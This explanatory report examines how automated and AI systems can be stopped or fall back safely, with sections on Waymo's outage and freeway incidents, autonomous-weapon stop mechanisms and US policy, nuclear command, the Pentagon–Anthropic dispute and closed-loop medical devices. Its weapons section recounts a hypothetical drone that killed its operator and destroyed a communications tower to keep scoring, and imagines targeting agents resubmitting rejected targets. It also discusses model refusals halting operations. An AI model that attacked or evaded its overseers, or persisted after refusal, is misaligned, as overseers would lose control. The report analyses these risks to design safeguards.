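On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

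City officials described more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the underlying figure was nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. One car could account for several of them. There was about one long stoppage for every four or five of the 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed, which makes the number of crossings less reassuring.

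The delays affected the emergency services. According to SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. Firefighters can ask a remote operator to move a stalled car, but they can't always get through, and sometimes the operator can't move it.

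Waymo told the city that it employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but a queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. If all 70 were on duty and each request took a minute, they could answer 70 a minute. If 100 a minute arrived, 600 cars would be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car would wait nearly nine minutes. Cars stuck behind other cars could lengthen the queue further, and Smith saw some robotaxis blocking others in the footage.

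Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. This was much better than the stops the cars had made on their own, because it got them out of the way. The company has since given its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", and says it can now bring in more staff during major incidents.

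### The freeway incidents of November 2026

Waymo's cars had stopped too readily in December, but eleven months later the complaint was that they did not stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

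This is one of the clearest recent cases of a machine in public use failing to follow an order to hold back. The footage cannot show whether the software failed to recognise the patrol cars as an order or recognised the order but planned the wrong response. The officers could not command the car directly, so they relied on its software to interpret what its sensors detected. When that failed, one of them had to use a patrol car as a barrier.

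California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same problem, and that the latest incidents happened after the company had taken corrective action.

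Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended all its freeway rides, including those outside California, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Potter also cites company figures showing that Waymo's cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports a separate analysis by the newspaper, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling but did not compare the cars with human drivers.

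These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer on average, and a city that banned them might well see more people hurt. But the figures cover only crashes, so they leave out a car that blocks an ambulance or drives past road workers without hitting anyone. A good average also doesn't show that a car will respond correctly to an officer's order, because most trips never involve one.

Making a car more likely to proceed helps at a dark traffic light but is dangerous at a closed lane, so no single level of caution would have prevented both kinds of incident. There is no evidence that the changes Waymo made after the outage contributed to the freeway incidents. A better remedy would be to notify cars of closures in a way that doesn't rely on them recognising cones or patrol cars. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments proposed sending their "avoid the area" notices straight to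 Waymo's software. KQED reports that the company's manager for incident response could not commit to this at the hearing in March 2026.

### What a usable manual fallback needs

People can take over from an AI only where there is time for them to act. The Spanish operators had to connect reactors by hand, which was useless in a cascade lasting seconds. For tasks that fast, the fallback has to be simpler automation. Manual operation can work for slower jobs, such as scheduling power stations or moving a parked car, if the organisation has kept the staff, practice and equipment for it.

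A company needs enough staff for the worst day, which is hard to justify when the AI normally does most of the work. Failures also tend to happen together. A power cut can disrupt hundreds of driverless cars at once, and a fault in a grid agent could leave every station it controls waiting for instructions. A company could manage with fewer people if its equipment stayed in a safe condition for longer. For example, a car that parks at the kerb instead of stopping in the middle of an intersection can wait an hour for help.

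Those people also need practice. CISA and its partners recommend keeping operators involved in decisions, partly because this maintains skills that are critical in an emergency. They also suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. Watching an agent work is a poor substitute for doing the job, so operators probably need regular shifts with the agent switched off, at times when a mistake would do little harm.

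Much can go wrong in a procedure that people rarely use, such as restarting a grid. After the Iberian collapse, several regions tried and failed to restart from their own power stations, and had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years, along with joint exercises between grid operators and power producers. That interval may suit the equipment, but the people who run it could forget a good deal in three years.

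The fallback's equipment also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. During the Iberian restoration, voice communications failed at power stations and local network companies. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice links and remote readings, independent of the public telephone network. Smith points out the same weakness in driverless cars, which could not receive remote help if a power cut took down all wireless communications. People clearing the road would then need a way to move each car themselves, without going through the company.

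## Weapons and military systems: abort orders, lost links and human judgement

Armed forces expect an enemy to cut their communications deliberately, whereas a driverless car loses its remote help by accident. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and spoofing imitates it. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when no order can reach it, even if its AI controller obeys every order it receives.

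### Ways to stop a weapon

A weapon is easiest to stop before launch, when the operator can withhold release. Arming and fuzing safeties add an interlock that keeps the warhead from detonating until the weapon has left the launcher and travelled a minimum distance. Jamming the weapon has no effect at this stage, but jamming can keep a distant commander's order to hold fire from reaching the crew.

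Operators can order some weapons to abort after launch. The operator of a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives onto a target, may watch through its camera and call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. This requires a working link and a guidance computer that carries out the order. Unlike the X-62A, which carried a safety pilot who could disengage its AI pilots, a munition has nobody aboard to intervene. Other weapons have no abort function. Once an aircraft releases a Storm Shadow cruise missile, for example, the crew cannot redirect or destroy it.

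Designers can also give a weapon limits on where and for how long it may operate. These limits still work when the link is down. An enemy can defeat a geographic limit by spoofing the satellite signals that the weapon uses to find its position, whereas a clock is harder to fool. A time limit also restricts how far a malfunctioning weapon can stray:

*area within reach = π × (speed × time)²*

For a munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the results are:

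| Time before the weapon shuts down | Greatest distance | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7 km | 9 km² |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 km² |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 km | 873 km² |
| 30 minutes | 50 km | 7,854 km² |

Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter. If an AI agent flies the munition, the timer should be a separate circuit that disarms the warhead, so the agent cannot extend its own time limit.

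A flight termination system is the closest equivalent to a plant's safety instrumented system. It has its own receiver, battery and explosive charge or other device for ending the flight, so a safety officer on the ground can trigger it even if the missile's guidance computer has failed. US test ranges share a standard, RCC 319, that requires a reliability of 0.999, or one failure in 1,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. In some newer systems, an onboard computer ends the flight without an order from the ground if the missile leaves its permitted corridor.

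Armed forces use systems that destroy a missile by remote command mainly in tests, because in combat an enemy who learned the termination code could use it to destroy the missile. Stix and colleagues found that US defence documents often use "loss of control" to mean an adversary taking control of a weapon, whereas AI researchers usually mean that no human has control. A stop command protects against an AI that goes wrong, but an adversary could also use it, so it needs strong authentication.

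| Way to stop | What it depends on | If the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding release | The crew and the launcher | Still works, if the crew holds fire without fresh orders |
| In-flight abort | The link and the weapon's own computer | Fails |
| Time limit | A clock on the weapon | Still works |
| Geographic limit | The weapon's estimate of its position | Works unless the position is wrong |
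| Flight termination from the ground | A separate receiver and charge | Fails, unless loss of signal also triggers it |
| Automatic flight termination | An onboard computer with its own navigation | Works unless the position is wrong |

### What a weapon should do when it loses its link

If a weapon halts when it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by disrupting the link, but if it continues, the operator can no longer recall it. The choice depends partly on how often an operator would want to call off an attack after losing the link.

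Suppose a force launches 100 munitions at targets its operators have chosen, and the enemy jams the links to 50 of them. In 4 per cent of attacks, something changes on the way that would make the operator abort, such as civilians arriving or soldiers surrendering. If the jammed munitions halt, the force loses 48 attacks it still wanted and avoids 2 it would have aborted. If they continue, all 50 attacks go ahead, including those 2.

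Once the enemy discovers that jamming makes the munitions halt, it also has a reason to jam all 100. If they continue instead, the enemy gains much less by jamming them, but more attacks go ahead with nobody able to stop them. The 4 per cent would vary by mission. It might be close to zero for an ammunition depot two minutes away and far higher for a vehicle half an hour away, so a single rule for every mission would be a poor choice.

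Intermediate rules are possible when a link is lost. A reusable drone can fly home or circle somewhere safe while it tries to reconnect. A munition can continue only against the target its operator chose, and disarm itself if it cannot find that target. Letting an AI weapon look for a new target after losing contact is the riskiest rule, because the weapon may then attack something that no person has considered.

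The military case for allowing some autonomy is strong. War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical as US forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It also objects to the phrase "human in the loop", because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. This is true of artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing. But a shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where somebody aimed it, whereas a munition that searches for half an hour selects its target after launch, using information its operator may never see.

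Defensive weapons also have very little time to respond. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 900 metres a second will hit a ship 30 seconds after coming over the horizon 27 kilometres away. If several arrive together, the crew cannot assess each one before firing. Switching off the ship's automatic defences would protect friendly aircraft nearby but could get the crew killed.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

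The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find them, rank them or time the shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" from the 2012 definition, but the directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same.

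The directive requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with it. A commander might exercise that judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding to send an autonomous weapon into an area that contains only enemy ships. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, a phrase that, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, never appeared in Pentagon policy.

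Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. If the enemy has jammed the link, such a weapon cannot get that input and must terminate the engagement. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule, so a weapon that is still within its time and area may continue.

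The earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost contact did not select and engage new targets by itself. The 2023 version omits this requirement. A drone that started choosing its own targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode and would generally need senior approval, so officials can now allow what was previously prohibited for this class of weapon.

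Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt if the systems target equipment and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons under review.

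For supervised weapons, the directive sets a requirement similar to process safety time. Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. However, not every autonomous weapon has to be supervised.

Testers must use realistic conditions, including enemies who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Replacing the AI model in an autonomous weapon could well require such a review, which would be a problem for a force that wanted a new model every few months.

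The directive also applies the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the department must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle sets no time limit and does not specify how it applies to a weapon out of contact. Preset limits might satisfy it, but a timer cannot detect unintended behaviour and would stop the weapon only when the time ran out.

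### Changes in 2026, and British policy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year, which is its first fixed revision cycle. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

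NSPM-11 requires AI to be "controllable" but does not mention the governable principle. It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Corrective action could include switching the system off, but the definition does not specifically require this. The governable principle probably remains in force, because in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still comparing military projects with six tenets that developed from the 2020 principles.

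The GAO's findings suggest that the Pentagon applies its AI guidelines unevenly. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some at an early stage. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Monitoring matters because someone must notice unintended behaviour before they can deactivate a system for it. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

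The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed on 10 June, would put firmer requirements into law, including methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

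The bill would have the Pentagon's independent test office check these systems, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The office already has trouble keeping up. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office's oversight list covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons.

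Those programmes will probably multiply. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September that directs the Pentagon to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year.

Britain's wording emphasises supervision more. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts the American phrase with "appropriate human oversight" in Joint Service Publication 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI. The ministry's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That is closer to a ban than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the British policy accepts that people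 can exercise control by setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand, so a British weapon might also legitimately continue after losing its link. Both countries decide case by case what counts as "appropriate".

### Patriot, Fire Scout and the drone that attacked its operator

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide. They could have withheld fire, but they trusted the classification.

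Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, explains that the crew had received an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it then fired without anyone ordering it to shoot. Keeping the launchers on standby had been the last safeguard, and the crew removed it without realising that the system would fire.

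The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators learned to trust the software. It added that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in 2003 the batteries faced few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The automatic mode was dangerous in those conditions, and the people who could have switched it off did not know that they needed to.

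On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with an unarmed Fire Scout helicopter drone during a test in Maryland. The drone should have returned to base automatically, but it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control roughly half an hour later. The Navy blamed a software fault. The drone was not resisting anyone, but its lost-link routine failed when it was needed. A separate flight termination system triggered by the airspace boundary would not have depended on that routine, though destroying a helicopter over a populated area has its own risks.

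The most famous case is a hypothetical one that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment, adding, "We've never run that experiment".

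The story is therefore not evidence about how any AI behaves, but it does illustrate a design error. The imaginary drone could still earn points after it lost contact. If losing its link had disarmed it, it would have gained nothing by destroying the tower. Making a weapon halt when it loses its link thus gives some protection against the AI controlling it, but also lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming the link.

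### Agents that plan operations and recommend targets

If an agent only recommends targets, a person can prevent a strike by refusing to act on the recommendation. This seems safer than relying on an abort order because it does not depend on a working link to the weapon, but the person may defer to the agent, as the Patriot crew deferred to their software, or have too little time to check the recommendation.

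Officers are likely to miss more mistakes when they have less time to review each target. For example, an agent that proposes 60 targets an hour gives a single officer one minute for each. Over ten hours it makes 600 proposals, and if 5 per cent are wrong, 30 of them are mistakes. An officer with enough time might catch 80 per cent of the mistakes and miss 6. If the pace cuts that to 20 per cent, the officer misses 24, even though a person has approved every strike. These percentages are assumptions, but the effect of time pressure is hard to dispute. Making the agent more accurate would help, but officers who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully.

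The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions and envisions future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine because the new chapter concerns the future.

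The change would reverse what happens when nobody responds. If an officer has to approve each action, nothing happens when the connection is lost or the officer is overloaded. If the officer can only veto actions that the AI has started, those actions continue unless the officer responds. A headquarters would then face the same choice as the designer of a munition. It could require approval for attacks on people or near civilians, and rely on vetoes for urgent defence against missiles.

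In June the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders faster access to information. It says human judgement will stay at the centre of every targeting decision. A further difficulty is that an agent can persist after an officer rejects a target. An agent trained to complete its task might propose the target again an hour later with a different justification, perhaps to a different officer. The software should record each refusal and resubmit a rejected target only with new evidence. The agent should also have no account that can send orders to weapons, so that a refusal still holds whatever the agent does next.

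It is unclear how far Directive 3000.09 applies to such agents. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which might exempt a planning agent in a headquarters. Yet it counts finding and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap but also bring much ordinary office software into the directive's review, so the Pentagon would need a way to exclude tools that have no real influence on a strike.

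### Nuclear command and international talks

Nobody can recall a US intercontinental missile or destroy it in flight, so any stop has to come before launch. Nuclear planners call their basic difficulty the always/never problem, because the weapons must always work when a leader authorises them and never work otherwise. A safeguard against unauthorised launch may also block an authorised one. A switch for cancelling launches would therefore reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch but make an authorised one less reliable.

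In September 1983, a Soviet duty officer may have prevented a disaster by refusing to trust a machine. An early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. With several minutes to think, the officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, and the system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as launches. It is unclear whether an AI trained on past examples would have drawn the same inference.

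The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter, to retaliate after a strike had killed its leaders. By most accounts, if it lost contact with the leadership and detected signs of nuclear explosions, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. A lost link would thus have moved the system closer to firing. The officers would have been the remaining check, and replacing them with an AI agent would remove it.

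The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not cover AI that selects nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. It also would not stop an AI from influencing the launch decision. A president with only a few minutes to act on an AI's assessment that an attack is under way would have little time to check it, much like the officer with 60 targets an hour.

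Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, they discussed AI more broadly. According to China's account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both governments meant it, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each shot or only that an officer switched the system on.

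On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

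Verification would be difficult in either case. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone might need approval before each attack or be able to attack without it, depending on a software setting. A state could comply during an inspection and change the setting afterwards. Rules requiring tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack might be easier to check, although states would be reluctant to show those records to an enemy.

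### Who holds the off switch

When an armed force uses a commercial AI model, the supplier may also be able to stop it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can close the account. If it runs on the military's own network, the supplier may have no access, but the model can still refuse tasks that the supplier trained it to refuse. Such a refusal could halt the model's work during an operation without an order from anyone in the chain of command.

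This was the main issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

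Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and is considering seeking further review.

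The majority's concern had some basis in experience. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the opinion found that restrictions built into Claude had prevented it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The judges concluded from this that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". If a ship had 30 seconds to stop a missile, a refusal would be as dangerous as a radar failure.

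The published accounts do not describe Anthropic switching off a model during an operation. Judge Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had written the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company openly building safety restrictions into its products. Part of Anthropic's argument was that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The courts did not have to settle that question, and a ruling that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier does not show that the supplier was wrong about reliability.

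For future contracts, NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. One good reason for this is that a supplier's remote switch gives an enemy another target. Another is that most people would not want a company's executives to be able to halt a lawful operation that an elected government had ordered.

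But the supplier's access has also been useful for safety. In most of the 2026 incidents, the developers discovered that their agents had misbehaved, sometimes weeks late, and then cut the agents' access. If a military model runs where its developer cannot see or reach it, the armed forces have to do that work themselves. They need their own monitoring, people who understand the model, a way to withdraw it from every unit at once, and a fallback for each unit that loses it. They would have to practise the withdrawal in stand-down drills. Three of the 10 officials in the GAO's survey could not say whether anyone would be monitoring their system.

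## Healthcare: closed-loop devices and agents in hospital software

A hospital that loses an AI system can rarely postpone treatment, because the patient is still ill, whereas a military headquarters can sometimes postpone an operation. Designers of closed-loop devices, which measure a patient and adjust treatment without a person approving each change, have worked for years on how to keep patients safe when the system stops. AI agents in hospital software are newer, and often the only safeguard against a dangerous order is a warning that the user can dismiss.

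### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system gives it to them through a pump. A sensor under the skin typically sends a glucose reading every five minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to decide how much insulin the pump should deliver. A simplified version of the decision is:

*correction dose = (glucose reading − target) ÷ fall per unit of insulin − insulin still active*

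Suppose the glucose reading is 12 millimoles per litre, the target is 6, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. If no earlier correction is still active, the dose is 3 units. Insulin takes hours to work fully, so the next reading will still be close to 12. An algorithm that didn't subtract the insulin still active from earlier doses would give nearly 3 units again, and could give more than 30 units within an hour.

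If the sensor is wrong and the person's glucose is really 6, three units would push it towards zero, which would kill the person unless somebody gave them sugar. A separate dose limit can prevent this. If the pump never allows more than 1 unit of correction insulin to be active at once, glucose falls only to about 4, near the bottom of the normal range. However, a person whose glucose really is 12 will wait longer for it to come down. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limits on the rate of delivery and on the total, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to.

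If glucose is low or falling fast, the pump suspends insulin. This resembles an interlock, but it acts slowly because the insulin already under the skin keeps working, so the person may still need to eat something sweet. Suspension also usually depends on the same sensor as the dose. If that sensor reads 6 mmol/L too high, a dangerous level of 3 shows as 9 and the pump keeps delivering insulin. The dose limit still works because it caps the amount of insulin regardless of the glucose reading.

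If the sensor falls off, the algorithm has no readings. Stopping the insulin would be safe only briefly, since pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies and can become seriously ill within hours. The pump therefore returns to a preset rate and alerts the user. That rate suits an ordinary day, but it could be too high for someone who has just run ten kilometres, and the user may sleep through the alert.

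These protections would work much the same way if an AI agent replaced the algorithm, as long as the agent could not change the dose limit or the preset rate.

### Ventilators

A ventilator breathes for patients who can't, and some models also adjust the oxygen automatically. If one stops, the time left depends on how much oxygen is in the patient's lungs:

*minutes of oxygen = oxygen in the lungs ÷ oxygen used per minute*

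A stop command for the oxygen controller must leave ventilation running, because the oxygen in a patient's lungs can run out within minutes. An adult's lungs might hold 2.5 litres of gas between breaths. If the patient has been breathing ordinary air, about 0.35 litres of that is oxygen, which lasts less than a minute and a half because a resting body uses about 0.25 litres a minute. A patient who has been breathing nearly pure oxygen might have about nine minutes, but damaged lungs hold less.

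Returning to a preset rate when the controller fails works for insulin but could be dangerous with a ventilator. Suppose a patient with pneumonia starts on 40 per cent oxygen, and the controller gradually raises it to 80 per cent as the lungs get worse. If the controller then fails and the ventilator returns to 40 per cent, the patient may not get enough oxygen. Holding the last setting and calling a nurse would usually be safer, because too much oxygen does harm more slowly than too little.

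The controller can also hide a patient's decline. FDA warns that a device may keep a measurement steady by changing the treatment, so the monitor's usual alarm never sounds. In this example, the patient's oxygen level looks normal all night while the oxygen setting needed to keep it there doubles. The nurse should get alerts about the rising setting as well as the patient's oxygen level.

### Fallback modes, alarms and updates

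IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for closed-loop medical controllers, and the FDA's guidance relies on it heavily. Both use the term fallback mode for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The FDA asks manufacturers to ensure that a device in fallback mode does not interfere with a user who is taking over. It also asks them to allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to test whether users can do what the fallback requires.

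If an automated anaesthesia system loses its sensor, its alarm should report the fault and also show how much drug the system has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and why the automatic mode ended. When the anaesthetist switches the system back on, it should prompt them to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise it could give a second dose on top of the anaesthetist's. The guidance also recommends logging mode changes and clinicians' interventions to help investigate accidents.

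These recommendations address several problems that an AI agent's stop button would also have. FDA lists complacency and loss of skill among the hazards of automation. But the fallback starts only if the device detects the fault, so a slowly drifting sensor could defeat it, as one did in RISE's simulated kiln. The guidance is also not binding and has no specific recommendations on machine learning; FDA advises companies to discuss learned controllers with the agency individually.

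A learned controller may also change after it goes on sale. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A maker of insulin systems might plan to retrain its algorithm every year, provided each version passes the same tests and keeps the same dose limits. Such a plan would not normally cover offering the system to a new group of patients.

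This arrangement works when a company can say in advance what will change. It seems a poor fit for an agent whose supplier replaces the language model every few months, because nobody can describe how the next model will behave.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, is the best-known case of a computer-controlled medical device failing. It failed because its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had removed independent protections. The machine used a weak electron beam for shallow tumours. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the target in and out. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the beam would hit the patient directly.

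An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the computer did. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis largely excluded software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

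*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses that occurred when only 11 Therac-25 machines were in use.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The beam burned a woman's chest and shoulder. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | The machine kept pausing and showed that it had given no dose, so the operator kept telling it to proceed. The patient's hip suffered severe damage. She died of her cancer in November. |
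| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | A woman's hip reddened in stripes. Staff did not recognise an overdose and went on treating her. |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The beam hit a man's back. He died of the overdose five months later. |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The same fault injured another man's brain. He died within three weeks. |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | The beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient died in April. |

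In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed the entry to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first, but the hospital's physicist and the operator eventually did by practising until they could type the correction fast enough.

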